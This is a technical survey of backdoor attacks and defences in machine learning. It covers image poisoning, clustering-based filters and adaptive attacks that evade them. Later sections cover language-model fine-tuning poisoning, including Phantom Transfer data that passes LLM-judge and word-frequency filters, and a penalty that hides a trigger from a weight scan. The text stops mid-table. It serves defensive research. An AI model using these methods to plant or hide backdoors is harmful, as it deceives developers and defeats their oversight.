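# Why Single-Stage Backdoor Defences Fail Against Adaptive Attackers

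## Backdoors, the three stages of defence, and the adaptive attacker

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or property chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The attacker may plant it by altering some of the training data or by tampering with the model itself. Researchers have published defences since 2018, and most act at only one stage: on the training data, on the trained model, or on the inputs that reach the model in use. Many perform well against the attacks that were available to their designers but badly against an attacker who has read a description of the defence.

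### The simplest backdoors

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, first attacked networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, labelled the copies as a different digit, and trained a network on the enlarged set. They did this for all 90 pairs of true digit and false label. On clean images, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean images. On images with the lit pixel, the network failed to give the false label at most 0.09% of the time. That corner is always dark in normal MNIST images, so a normal image would not set off the backdoor by accident.

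The same method worked on photographs of traffic signs. With a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A patch is easy to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger thinly over the whole image instead, in an attack now usually known as Blend. If x is a clean image and k a pattern of the same size, the poisoned image is

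α·k + (1 − α)·x

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. With random noise as the pattern and α at 0.2, the change is hard to notice by eye. Chen and colleagues added 115 such images, all labelled as one person, to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000. An attacker can apply the pattern more strongly in use than in training, and this matters a good deal: at α = 0.5 the model took 97.43% of triggered faces for the target person, against 53.74% at α = 0.2. Accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, where an unpoisoned model scored 97.83%.

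### Notation, with numbers

Take a training set of n pairs (x, y), each an input and its label. The attacker picks k of these pairs, a function T that adds the trigger, and a target class t. Each chosen pair (x, y) becomes (T(x), t) and the rest stay as they were. The poison rate is k/n. If F is the model that results, two probabilities over fresh test data describe the attack:

Clean accuracy = Pr[F(x) = y]

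Attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[F(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t]

The condition y ≠ t, from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Some definitions omit it, including the one in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Without the condition, a model with no backdoor would show an ASR of about 10% on ten equally common classes.

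Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor. The poison rate is 75/50,000, or 0.15%. Suppose the poisoned model labels 9,200 of 10,000 clean test images correctly and assigns the target class to 8,550 of the 9,000 test images from other classes once they carry the trigger. Its clean accuracy is then 92% and its ASR is 95%.

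Suppose the defender runs a filter over the training set. The filter's true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags. At rates of 80% and 5%, it catches 60 of the 75 poisoned images and discards about 2,500 clean ones, so fewer than one in forty of the discarded images is poisoned. Whether the remaining 15 poisoned images can still plant a backdoor depends on the attack, so the detection rate alone is not enough to judge whether a defence has worked.

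### Dirty and clean labels

Most poisoned images in a BadNets attack have plainly wrong labels, and researchers call this dirty-label poisoning. Turner and colleagues showed that it is easy to detect. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 poisoned images, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A person looking through those 300 would see the wrong labels at once.

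In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels unchanged. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class (1,250 images), the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. A network can recognise a bird without the trigger, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. They then distorted the images slightly before adding the trigger, which made the content hard for the network to learn while a person could still see a bird. With that change, 75 images gave an ASR above 50% for half the classes. Clean-label attacks still generally need a higher poison rate and reach a lower ASR than attacks that change the labels, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

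### What the attacker controls

A data-only attacker can only alter or insert some training samples, and the victim trains the model. How much this attacker knows varies between threat models. Chen and colleagues assumed no knowledge of the victim's model or of the rest of the training set. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) allows the attacker to know the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the defences in place, and to alter up to half of the data, but still gives no control over training. A defence that is safe against one attacker can be vulnerable to another who knows no more but has more control.

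A supply-chain attacker trains or edits a model before handing it to the user. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside trainer, and accepts the returned model if it is accurate enough on held-out data. The trainer can poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. A user who downloads a ready-made model runs the same risk. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the most extreme case, in which the attacker may change any weight, and the defender can read every weight but does not know the trigger, the target class or the random choices behind the attack.

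### The three stages

At the data stage, the defender has the whole training set and can examine every sample and train trial models on it. Qi and colleagues also assume the defender has a small trusted set, of between 250 and 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. The trigger appears on only a handful of the thousands of training samples. Data-stage defences don't help someone who receives a model that is already trained.

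At the model stage, the defender has the weights and usually a few clean samples, but no training data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a user has downloaded an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a language model for some task. The user can inspect both the adapter and the base model and run any test inputs, but does not know the trigger, and so must either infer it or defend without it.

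At the inference stage, the model is already in use, and the defender sees inputs as they arrive, along with the model's outputs and sometimes its internal activations. If the attacker uses the backdoor, the trigger appears in the inputs the defender sees. The check has to be quick, and false alarms affect real users.

Some defences change the training process so that the model does not learn the backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 published defences, gives these their own category. It places nearly 60% of the defences after training, in a category that includes both checks on the model and checks on inputs. Training-process defences have requirements closest to those of the data stage, because the defender must hold the data and run the training, and the attacker can tamper only with the data. For example, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge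 Decoupling* (2026) adds a branch to the network to absorb whatever it learns first, because networks tend to learn poisoned samples sooner than clean ones. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) makes a similar division for language models, between defenders who train on collected data and face an attacker who inserts poisoned examples, and defenders who start from a finished model and face an attacker who built it.

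### The adaptive attacker

The usual definition of an adaptive attack comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has changed slightly to make a model with no backdoor err. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven shared a weakness, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The paper concludes that an evaluation must include an adaptive attack, defined as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence, and limited only by the threat model.

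For backdoors, the last condition means that the attacker gains knowledge but no extra control. An attack that edits weights does not refute a defence whose designers promised safety only against poisoned data. Within the threat model, though, one successful attack refutes a claim of security, so the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Athalye and colleagues also do not count computing time as protection, so slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

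### The argument against a single test

The case against single-stage defences runs as follows.

1. A defence tests for some property of the data, the model or the input, and treats whatever has the property as suspect.
2. The property is a side effect of the attacks known when the defence was designed. A backdoor can work without it.
3. An attacker who knows the test therefore keeps the backdoor and drops the property.
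4. A single-stage defence has no second test at another stage, so the backdoor gets through.

Qi and colleagues identify much the same weakness in defences that train a model on the suspect data and then look for odd behaviour on poisoned samples. These defences rely on the attack succeeding and leaving a recognisable trace. That trace may be faint, for instance when the poison rate is low, or the attacker may have deliberately suppressed it.

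An experiment on small language models goes through all the steps. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase came first. The defence subtracts the weights of a trusted model, fine-tuned from the same base model on clean data, from those of the suspect model. It then scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it, and compares the scores with those from pairs of clean fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. Yet when Khilar reset every scanned weight to its original value, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 0.97. The test had detected a trace of the backdoor and not the mechanism that makes it work, as step 2 requires.

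Khilar then tested an adaptive attack by adding the defender's own score to the training objective as a penalty. The defence had found the trigger in both designs tested, but with the penalty it found neither, at any of four penalty strengths. The attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88. The sample is small, with only one training run per design at each strength. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at some single place in the network and only the combined ranking missed it, so a finer test might recover it. An attacker who knew of that test could presumably penalise its score as well.

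Step 4 matters because changing an attack to evade one test can expose it to another. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. Outlier detection catches malicious updates that differ greatly from the rest, so an attacker facing only detection sends small updates. Retraining on clean data erases backdoors that came from small differences, so an attacker facing only retraining sends large ones. Fenaux and colleagues broke 13 existing defences with attacks tuned in this way, using at most four malicious participants out of twenty. Their own proposed defence combines the two methods. Detection and retraining do not correspond exactly to the three stages, but the same reasoning applies.

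### Where the argument can fail

The second step is the weakest, because a backdoor may need some properties to work. Any working backdoor sends triggered inputs to the target class, and any poisoned dataset has to teach the model that link. If a test measured the link directly, the attacker could not remove what it measured without breaking the backdoor. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR), and so usually measures something that tends to accompany it. It would take a proof to settle whether a defence could ever avoid assuming something about the attack.

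Dropping the property may also weaken the attack too much or make it too difficult. Attackers can do without wrong labels, but the naive clean-label attack hardly worked, and the repaired version is harder to carry out. Another evasion may avoid such drawbacks, so a defender can count only on those that remain in the attacker's best option. In another of Khilar's attacks, the backdoor sat in the later layers, and weight changes copied from an innocent model filled the first thirteen. This hid the trigger every time but destroyed the backdoor in four models out of eight. Random noise of the same size hid the trigger equally well and destroyed none of the backdoors.

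An attacker's ability to adapt also depends on how much control they have over training. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes an attack on defences that look for a difference between clean and triggered inputs in the model's latent representations, the vectors of internal activations for each input. The attack trains a second network to tell the two kinds of input apart, and trains the model until that network can no longer do so. A supply-chain attacker can do this, but a data-only attacker cannot add anything to the victim's training objective and has to look for poisoned samples that produce a similar effect when the victim trains on them.

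The defender also moves last against the data-only attacker, which Qi and colleagues call a "home field" advantage. Their method mixes randomly labelled clean images into training, so that the model can no longer learn what ordinary images look like but still learns the link between trigger and target class. It then flags the samples that the model still fits as suspect. The defender creates this difference between poisoned and clean samples after the attacker has committed to a dataset, and the difference depends on the same link as the backdoor. To evade detection, the attacker has to weaken that link, which lowers the ASR, or find a trigger that the model learns no more easily than it learns the clean images.

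## Finding poisoned images by clustering their internal representations

A backdoored network assigns both clean and poisoned training images to the target class, but for different reasons. If the target class is "deer", it classifies a clean deer by its shape and colouring, but a truck with a trigger by the trigger. One family of data-stage defences assumes that, because of this difference, the network's latent representations of clean and poisoned samples form separate clusters. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this the latent separability assumption. A defender who relies on it trains a network on the suspect data, looks for a second cluster within each class, deletes the samples in any such cluster and retrains from scratch.

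### Spectral Signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed a method that later work still uses as a baseline. The method runs the following steps on each class.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset and record the latent representation R(x) of every sample in the class, usually from one of the last layers.
2. Average these representations and subtract the average from each, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
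3. Find the top singular vector v of the matrix of centred representations. This is the direction in which the points vary most.
4. Score each sample by ((R(x) − average) · v)², its squared distance from the centre along v.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores. If the defender believes that the attacker has poisoned at most a fraction e of the class, the method removes 1.5e of it.

The defender does not know the target class, so every class goes through the same steps and loses some clean samples.

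Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In most runs, fewer than ten poisoned images remained after filtering. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network still assigned only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The method failed when they applied it directly to the pixels, because ordinary images differ from one another too much for a small trigger to stand out. Training amplifies the trigger in the network's internal representations because the trigger predicts the label so well.

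### When the shift is large enough to find

Suppose the attacker has poisoned a fraction e of the samples in a class. The clean and poisoned groups have the same spread, but their averages lie a distance D apart. The average of the whole class then lies eD from the clean average and (1 − e)D from the poisoned one. Along the line that joins the two groups, the gap between them adds this much to the variance:

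(1 − e)(eD)² + e((1 − e)D)² = e(1 − e)D²

The total variance in that direction is the natural variance plus e(1 − e)D². Spectral Signatures examines only the direction with the most variance, so it finds the shift only if this total exceeds the natural variance in every other direction.

Suppose e is 0.1, so e(1 − e) is 0.09, and the natural variance along the shift is 1. Suppose also that the natural variance is 4 along a rival direction at right angles to the shift. This direction might correspond to lighting or background.

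- If D = 10, the shift adds 9 and the total is 10, well above 4. The top singular vector points along the shift. Poisoned samples lie about 9 from the centre and clean ones about 1, so typical squared scores are around 81 and 1. Removing the top 15% takes out practically all the poison.
- If D = 2, the shift adds only 0.36 and the total is 1.36, below 4. The method scores samples along the rival direction, where poisoned and clean samples look alike. The top 15% then contains about 15% of the poisoned samples, which is no better than removing images at random.

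The two directions tie when the shift D is about 5.8. When the poisoned fraction e is 0.01, they tie at a D of about 17.4, so an attacker can hide by shrinking the shift or by poisoning fewer samples.

Tran and colleagues proved a stricter condition. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and D² is at least 6σ²/e, then some cut-off on the score separates the groups with at most a fraction e of each on the wrong side. In the example σ² is 4, so the condition requires D to be at least 15.5. This is larger than the D at which the shift becomes the top direction, because the guarantee holds for distributions of any shape.

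Their measurements fit the derivation. For clean CIFAR-10 bird images, the three largest singular values of the covariance matrix were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After they added plane images that carried the trigger and were labelled as birds, the values were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The original top two values reappear almost unchanged in second and third place, as if the poison had added a new direction above them.

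Tran and colleagues argued that such signatures put "a certain barrier" in the way of anyone designing an undetectable attack. But a backdoor does not need a large shift D. The network's last layer takes only the latent representation as input, so it would classify a triggered truck as a deer if the truck's representation exactly matched that of a clean deer. The defence depends on the tendency of standard training to produce a large shift.

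### Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE

Activation Clustering appeared in the same month as Spectral Signatures, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one behind the Blend attack. The method compresses the activations of the last hidden layer to ten dimensions, then splits each class in two with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres. K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poisoned images, so a further test is needed to tell whether it does. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and use the new network to classify the images in that cluster. The new network mostly assigns clean images to the class they are labelled with and poisoned images to the class they originally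 came from.

With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, the clustering distinguished poisoned from clean samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when applied to raw pixels. It also succeeded in a small test on film reviews. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues wrote that "there is no obvious way to circumvent the defense" for an attacker who controls only data. Such an attacker would have to make poisoned samples resemble the target class in the network's internal representations without choosing the network's design or training settings.

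Within a year, *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced TaCT, an attack that evades this kind of clustering. Its trigger works only on images from one source class. The attacker mislabels triggered images from that class as the target class, and adds "cover" images, which are triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. This forces the network to use the trigger together with the image's content, and the poisoned representations mix with the clean ones. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, Activation Clustering could catch 95% of the target classes only by wrongly flagging 77.5% of the clean classes. Its false positive rate against an ordinary attack was 0%.

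Tang and colleagues also proposed a defence against their own attack, called SCAn. It treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which is the same for the whole class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose, which follows the same distribution in every class. SCAn needs only a small clean dataset to estimate the variation. It then tests whether one identity or two better explain the representations in each class, and flags classes where two fit unusually well. In the GTSRB test, SCAn reduced the false positive rate against TaCT to 0.15%.

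They also attacked SCAn using knowledge of how it works. A search algorithm repeatedly adjusted the trigger to lower SCAn's score, retraining the network each time. The search had made no real progress after 10,000 rounds and a month on a machine with two graphics processors. But it varied only the trigger's appearance, so the result gives little assurance against an attacker who changes how the poisoned samples are labelled.

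*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses the failure in the D = 2 example, where the shift lies in a direction of low variance. An attacker can cause this by dividing the poisoned images among several triggers, for instance by adding one of several coloured pixels to each image, and then using all the triggers together at test time. In the worked example, suppose four groups, each 2.5% of the class, shift by 10 in four directions at right angles to one another. The shifts add at most 2.5 to the variance in any direction, so the variance along each shift is at most 3.5, which is still less than the variance in the rival direction. In an experiment with two pixels and 500 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures left enough poison for the retrained network to reach an ASR of 91.4%.

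SPECTRE first estimates the mean and covariance of the clean samples, using statistical methods that tolerate a small share of corrupted points. It then rescales the data so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. The variance along the rival direction falls from 4 to 1, so even the shift of D = 2, with a total variance of 1.36, becomes the top direction. But whitening cannot separate overlapping groups. If both groups follow a normal distribution, removing the 15% of samples farthest from the clean mean along the shift catches about 63% of the poison. That is much better than 15%, but over a third of the poison remains.

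A CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images, far too few to estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first keeps only the leading directions and chooses how many automatically. Its final score combines several directions, with more weight on the stronger ones, because a poisoned group may not line up with any single direction. Across nine attacks with one, two or three trigger pixels, the ASR after SPECTRE and retraining was at most 0.2%.

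### An attacker who controls training

All four defences work on representations from a trained network, and a supply-chain attacker can shape those representations directly. Tan and Shokri, whose *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* is the attack with a second network described earlier, train the model to minimise

classification loss − λ × discriminator loss

The discriminator is that second network, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to defeating it. The minus sign makes the model's total loss fall when the discriminator does badly. If a trained discriminator can do no better than guess, a simpler statistic such as a shift in the average is unlikely to separate the groups.

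Tan and Shokri poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a small white square and trained a VGG model, a standard image network. Without the extra term, Spectral Signatures left 2.4% of the poisoned samples in the target class, and the retrained model had an ASR of 1.5%. With the term, 46.9% of the poisoned samples remained and the ASR after retraining was 97.3%. Against Activation Clustering, the term raised the ASR after retraining from 1.9% to 96.2%, even though Tan and Shokri let the defender delete whichever cluster held more poison. For most combinations of network and dataset, the attacker needed 30 more passes over the training data.

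This attack assumes that the defender computes the representations with the attacker's model. A defender who holds the data can train a separate network, on which the attacker's extra loss has no direct effect. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tests a defence that does its own training against an attack that pulls the features of poisoned images towards those of clean ones. The defence reduced the attack's ASR from 80.84% to 1.90%. The paper's explanation is that the attack's stealth does not carry over to a model trained without the attacker's loss. But the defence does more than retrain, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of retraining.

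### Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch

Qi and colleagues looked for a data-only attack that would suppress the separation in a network the victim trains. They began with two explanations for the separation. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it swamps everything else in the representation. It may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the content of the image. Their attacks change the poisoned data in three ways to counter both effects.

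The most important change is that the attacker adds the trigger to images from all classes but relabels only some of them as the target class. Qi and colleagues call the relabelled images payload samples and the others regularisation samples. The network cannot fit the regularisation samples if the trigger alone decides the output, so it has to combine the trigger with ordinary image content. TaCT's cover images have a similar effect, but the network can still learn a simple rule, because the trigger works only on images from one class. Qi and colleagues prevent this by choosing at random which images keep their labels.

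Correctly labelled samples also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weaker triggers in training than at test time. The full trigger then gives a stronger signal than any the network saw with a correct label and still pushes the input into the target class. Chen, Liu and colleagues had used the same imbalance in their Blend attack to hide the trigger from people who inspect the data.

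The attacker also varies the triggers between training samples so that the poisoned representations scatter instead of clustering. This spreads the extra variance over several directions, much as the multi-pixel attack does.

Adaptive-Blend applies these changes to the Blend attack. It cuts the trigger picture into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each poisoned training image at α = 0.15. At test time it blends in the whole picture at α = 0.2. Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches. It puts one of them, partly transparent, on each poisoned training image and two at full strength on each test image. On CIFAR-10, each attack used 150 payload samples (0.3% of the training set). Adaptive-Blend added 150 regularisation samples and Adaptive-Patch added 300.

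Qi and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small standard image network, and averaged the results over three runs. They trained with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops) and used whichever result was better for the defender. The table gives the share of payload samples each defence removed, and the ASR before any defence and after SPECTRE.

| | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | BadNets | Adaptive-Patch |
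|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with no defence | 89.0% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Removed by Spectral Signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| Removed by Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Removed by SCAn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Removed by SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR after SPECTRE and retraining | 5.7% | 69.0% | 0.8% | 94.8% |

The clearest evidence comes from SPECTRE, which removed nearly all the poison from each of the six existing attacks in the comparison but almost none from the two adaptive ones. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 92% for both adaptive attacks.

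BadNets uses a different trigger from Adaptive-Patch, so it is not an ideal comparison. Qi and colleagues therefore tested Adaptive-Patch's four patches without the correctly labelled samples. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned samples and SCAn removed 92.0%, so the patches alone do not explain Adaptive-Patch's evasion.

### Attacks that evaded the filters without trying

Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of the Adaptive-Blend samples, but this is little evidence that adaptation defeated them, because they also removed none of the plain Blend samples. Both defences appear to have failed because the poison rate was low. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of plain Blend samples from 150 to 300, Activation Clustering removed 85.3% of them and SCAn removed 94.7%.

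Spectral Signatures has similar gaps. Hayase and colleagues tested it against an ordinary attack with a single trigger pixel. With 250 poisoned images, the ASR was 89.0% before filtering and 88.0% after. With 125, filtering and retraining raised the ASR from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the filter had deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones. Against one version of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack with 125 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures removed one of them, while SPECTRE removed all 125. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports the same weakness for an attack whose poisoned images have neither a visible trigger nor a wrong label. In that test, the defender knew the target class, and the filter could flag 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, the filter found none of the poisoned images.

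An attacker may need only use fewer samples or a subtler trigger to evade the older filters. Lowering the poison rate does not work against SPECTRE. When the attacker used only 50 plain Blend samples, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them and reduced the ASR to 8.7%.

### What the evasion costs

With no defence, Adaptive-Blend has an ASR of 76.5%, against 89.0% for plain Blend, and it needs 300 altered images where Blend needs 150. Adaptive-Patch also alters more images, 450 in total, but still reaches 97.5%. An attacker who can choose either attack would therefore lose little by using Adaptive-Patch, as long as nobody looks closely at the training images, because patches are easier to see than a faint blend.

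Removing any one part of the design makes the attack much less effective. Without the correctly labelled samples, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the Adaptive-Blend payload, and the ASR after retraining fell to 9.1%. With the correctly labelled samples but without the weaker and varied triggers, the ASR was 52.1% before any defence and 32.5% after SPECTRE. The number of correctly labelled samples also affects the attack. SPECTRE removed 37.1% of the payload with 100 of these samples and none with 200. With 450, the attack remained hidden, but its ASR with no defence fell to 56.5%.

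The attacker also has to choose the right number of payload samples. With 50, Adaptive-Blend had an ASR of only 18.1%, although Adaptive-Patch reached 75.1%. With close to 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect, because the network learns a strong signal from so many samples with related triggers, despite the regularisation. A data-only attacker cannot test the number on the victim's network, so choosing well takes some knowledge of the victim's data and training, or luck.

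The results vary with the dataset and the network. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network, Spectral Signatures removed 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend payload and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch payload, while the other three defences removed none. On GTSRB it removed 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch payload, but it also discarded about a quarter of the clean images. SPECTRE removed nothing from either adaptive attack on GTSRB, but it also removed nothing from plain Blend or TaCT. Spectral Signatures can therefore do better than SPECTRE, its more sophisticated successor, and a defender would not know in advance which to trust. A backdoor that evades these filters can still be weakened by defences at other stages. One method of repairing the trained model cut Adaptive-Blend's ASR to 9.5%, though clean accuracy fell to about 81%.

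### What remains detectable

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch reduce the separation between poisoned and clean samples but do not eliminate it. Qi and colleagues fitted the best straight boundary between the two groups, using their knowledge of which samples were poisoned, and found that the distributions still differed. A defender lacks that knowledge but might detect the same difference with a better statistic. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can ever make the two groups indistinguishable by poisoning data alone.

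Later detectors use whatever signal remains. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that both attacks also evade TED, which uses topological relations between representations instead of distances, and aims to make that approach robust to them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) separates the target class's normal features from whatever the backdoor adds. It reports strong results against Adaptive-Blend and against a variant built to defeat the defence. The variant's trigger is made from pieces of a dog's face so that it resembles normal content. The defence's designers built this variant themselves, just as Tang and colleagues built the trigger search that failed against their own defence, SCAn. Spectral Signatures is still used on other kinds of data, including program code, where *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025)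 tunes its settings.

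## Filtering poisoned text before a language model is fine-tuned

Developers often fine-tune language models on prompts and answers that outsiders or other models have written. An attacker who supplies some of this text is a data-only attacker, and the developer can try to remove the poison before training. Most text filters assume that harmful training text looks suspicious. A single sample may contain something a careful reader would notice, such as a strange word or a dangerous instruction. Or each sample may look harmless, and the poison shows only in the statistics of the whole dataset, such as one word appearing far too often. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Phantom Transfer*, using poisoned text from which they had already removed visible signs of the attacker's aim.

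### Four kinds of filter

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset. For each word w it computes

ratio(w) = (share of w among all words in the suspect data) / (share of w among all words in the reference data)

with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The filter deletes every sample that contains a word with a ratio above some threshold. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would delete at most 5% of a clean dataset.

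A judge model is a second language model that reads the training data. In the basic version, GPT-5.1-mini reads up to 1,000 random samples and describes any theme that looks like poisoning. It then checks every sample in the dataset against that description.

Paraphrasing uses a language model to rewrite every answer in different words, without deleting any. This should preserve the meaning but remove any unusual wording that carries the poison.

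Representation-based filters convert each prompt and answer into a vector and look for outliers or distinct clusters, as Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE do for images.

The first two filters, word frequency and the judge, work against some older attacks. On a dataset whose poisoned samples contained an odd inserted word, both caught every poisoned sample. The word-frequency filter flagged no clean samples, while the judge flagged 6.0% of them. Two other datasets change a model's behaviour through innocent-looking facts, one about Hitler's life and the other about Israeli food. Given a description of the attack, the judge caught every poisoned sample in both. The word-frequency filter caught all of the poisoned samples in the Hitler dataset but none in the food dataset. A stronger judge, GPT-5, caught every poisoned sample in two reconstructed attacks that hide a code in ordinary multiple-choice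 answers, though Draganov and colleagues had given it the codebook.

### From subliminal learning to Phantom Transfer

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a language model acquires a trait from text unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a "teacher" model that is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although no list mentions cats. The threat looked limited because the effect almost vanished when teacher and student came from different model families. An attacker would have needed to know which model the victim planned to train and persuade the victim to train it on lists of numbers.

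Draganov and colleagues removed both restrictions. They told a teacher model to favour a target and answer briefly, then gave it the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. They deleted every answer that referred to the target, using about 100 search patterns and then a judge model. The remaining answers look like data for training a model to be concise. For example, one answer in the pro-UK dataset explains an API as "A software intermediary."

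The four targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and the students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After training, each student answered 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite country". This attack has no trigger, so its ASR is the share of these answers that name the target.

After training on Gemma-3's data, the attack success rate averaged 51% across the 16 combinations of student and target, compared with less than 1% after training on answers Gemma-3 gave without the hidden instruction. With GPT-4.1's data, it averaged 37%. The pro-Stalin data from GPT-4.1 had almost no effect on any student, perhaps because GPT-4.1 did not adopt the attitude even when instructed to.

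The attack does not work reliably for every target. In a wider test with 30 public figures, it raised the ASR by at least ten percentage points for 11 of them on the largest student, Gemma-3 27B, and for six on each of two smaller versions. It can also damage the student's general ability. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, after training on Gemma-3's clean data, but between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned versions. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the drop was much smaller, from 70% to between 56% and 63%. A developer has no clean version of the dataset for comparison, but might investigate a score as low as 36%.

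### Telling the defender how the attack works

Draganov and colleagues reversed the usual adaptive test by fixing the attack and giving the defender information that no real defender would have. The informed judge received the name of the target, an account of how the teacher had produced the data, and a list of signs to look for. The informed word-frequency filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference. If defenders fail with this much help, those who have to guess the target will presumably do no better with the same tools.

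The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned samples, depending on the target. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2%, less than the 7.8% it flagged in a clean dataset. Word-frequency filtering flagged between 4.1% and 5.4%, compared with 3.6% of the clean data, mostly because of features such as code formatting.

The informed judge did find real traces. In the pro-UK data, it flagged "Tea. Rain.", given as two examples of a liquid, and y = mx + c, which is how British schools write the equation of a straight line. But its catch rate was low partly because the attacker had already run the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, over the data three times with an explanation of the attack, and had discarded every sample rated above zero. The informed judge was therefore searching data that a very similar judge had passed, so in this respect the attack was adaptive. The attacker didn't use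 paraphrasing or the representation-based filters to build the dataset, so those defences provide a more independent test.

### What each defence achieved

Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences, though one of them deletes a random 10% of the samples and is really a control. Another is a classifier built on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model. They trained it on labelled examples of clean text and of the poison for each of the four targets, and it then deleted everything it did not label clean. The table gives the ASR on GPT-4.1 Mini after each defence, with Gemma-3 as the teacher. The last column averages over all four students and all four targets where they ran that test.

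| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average, all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
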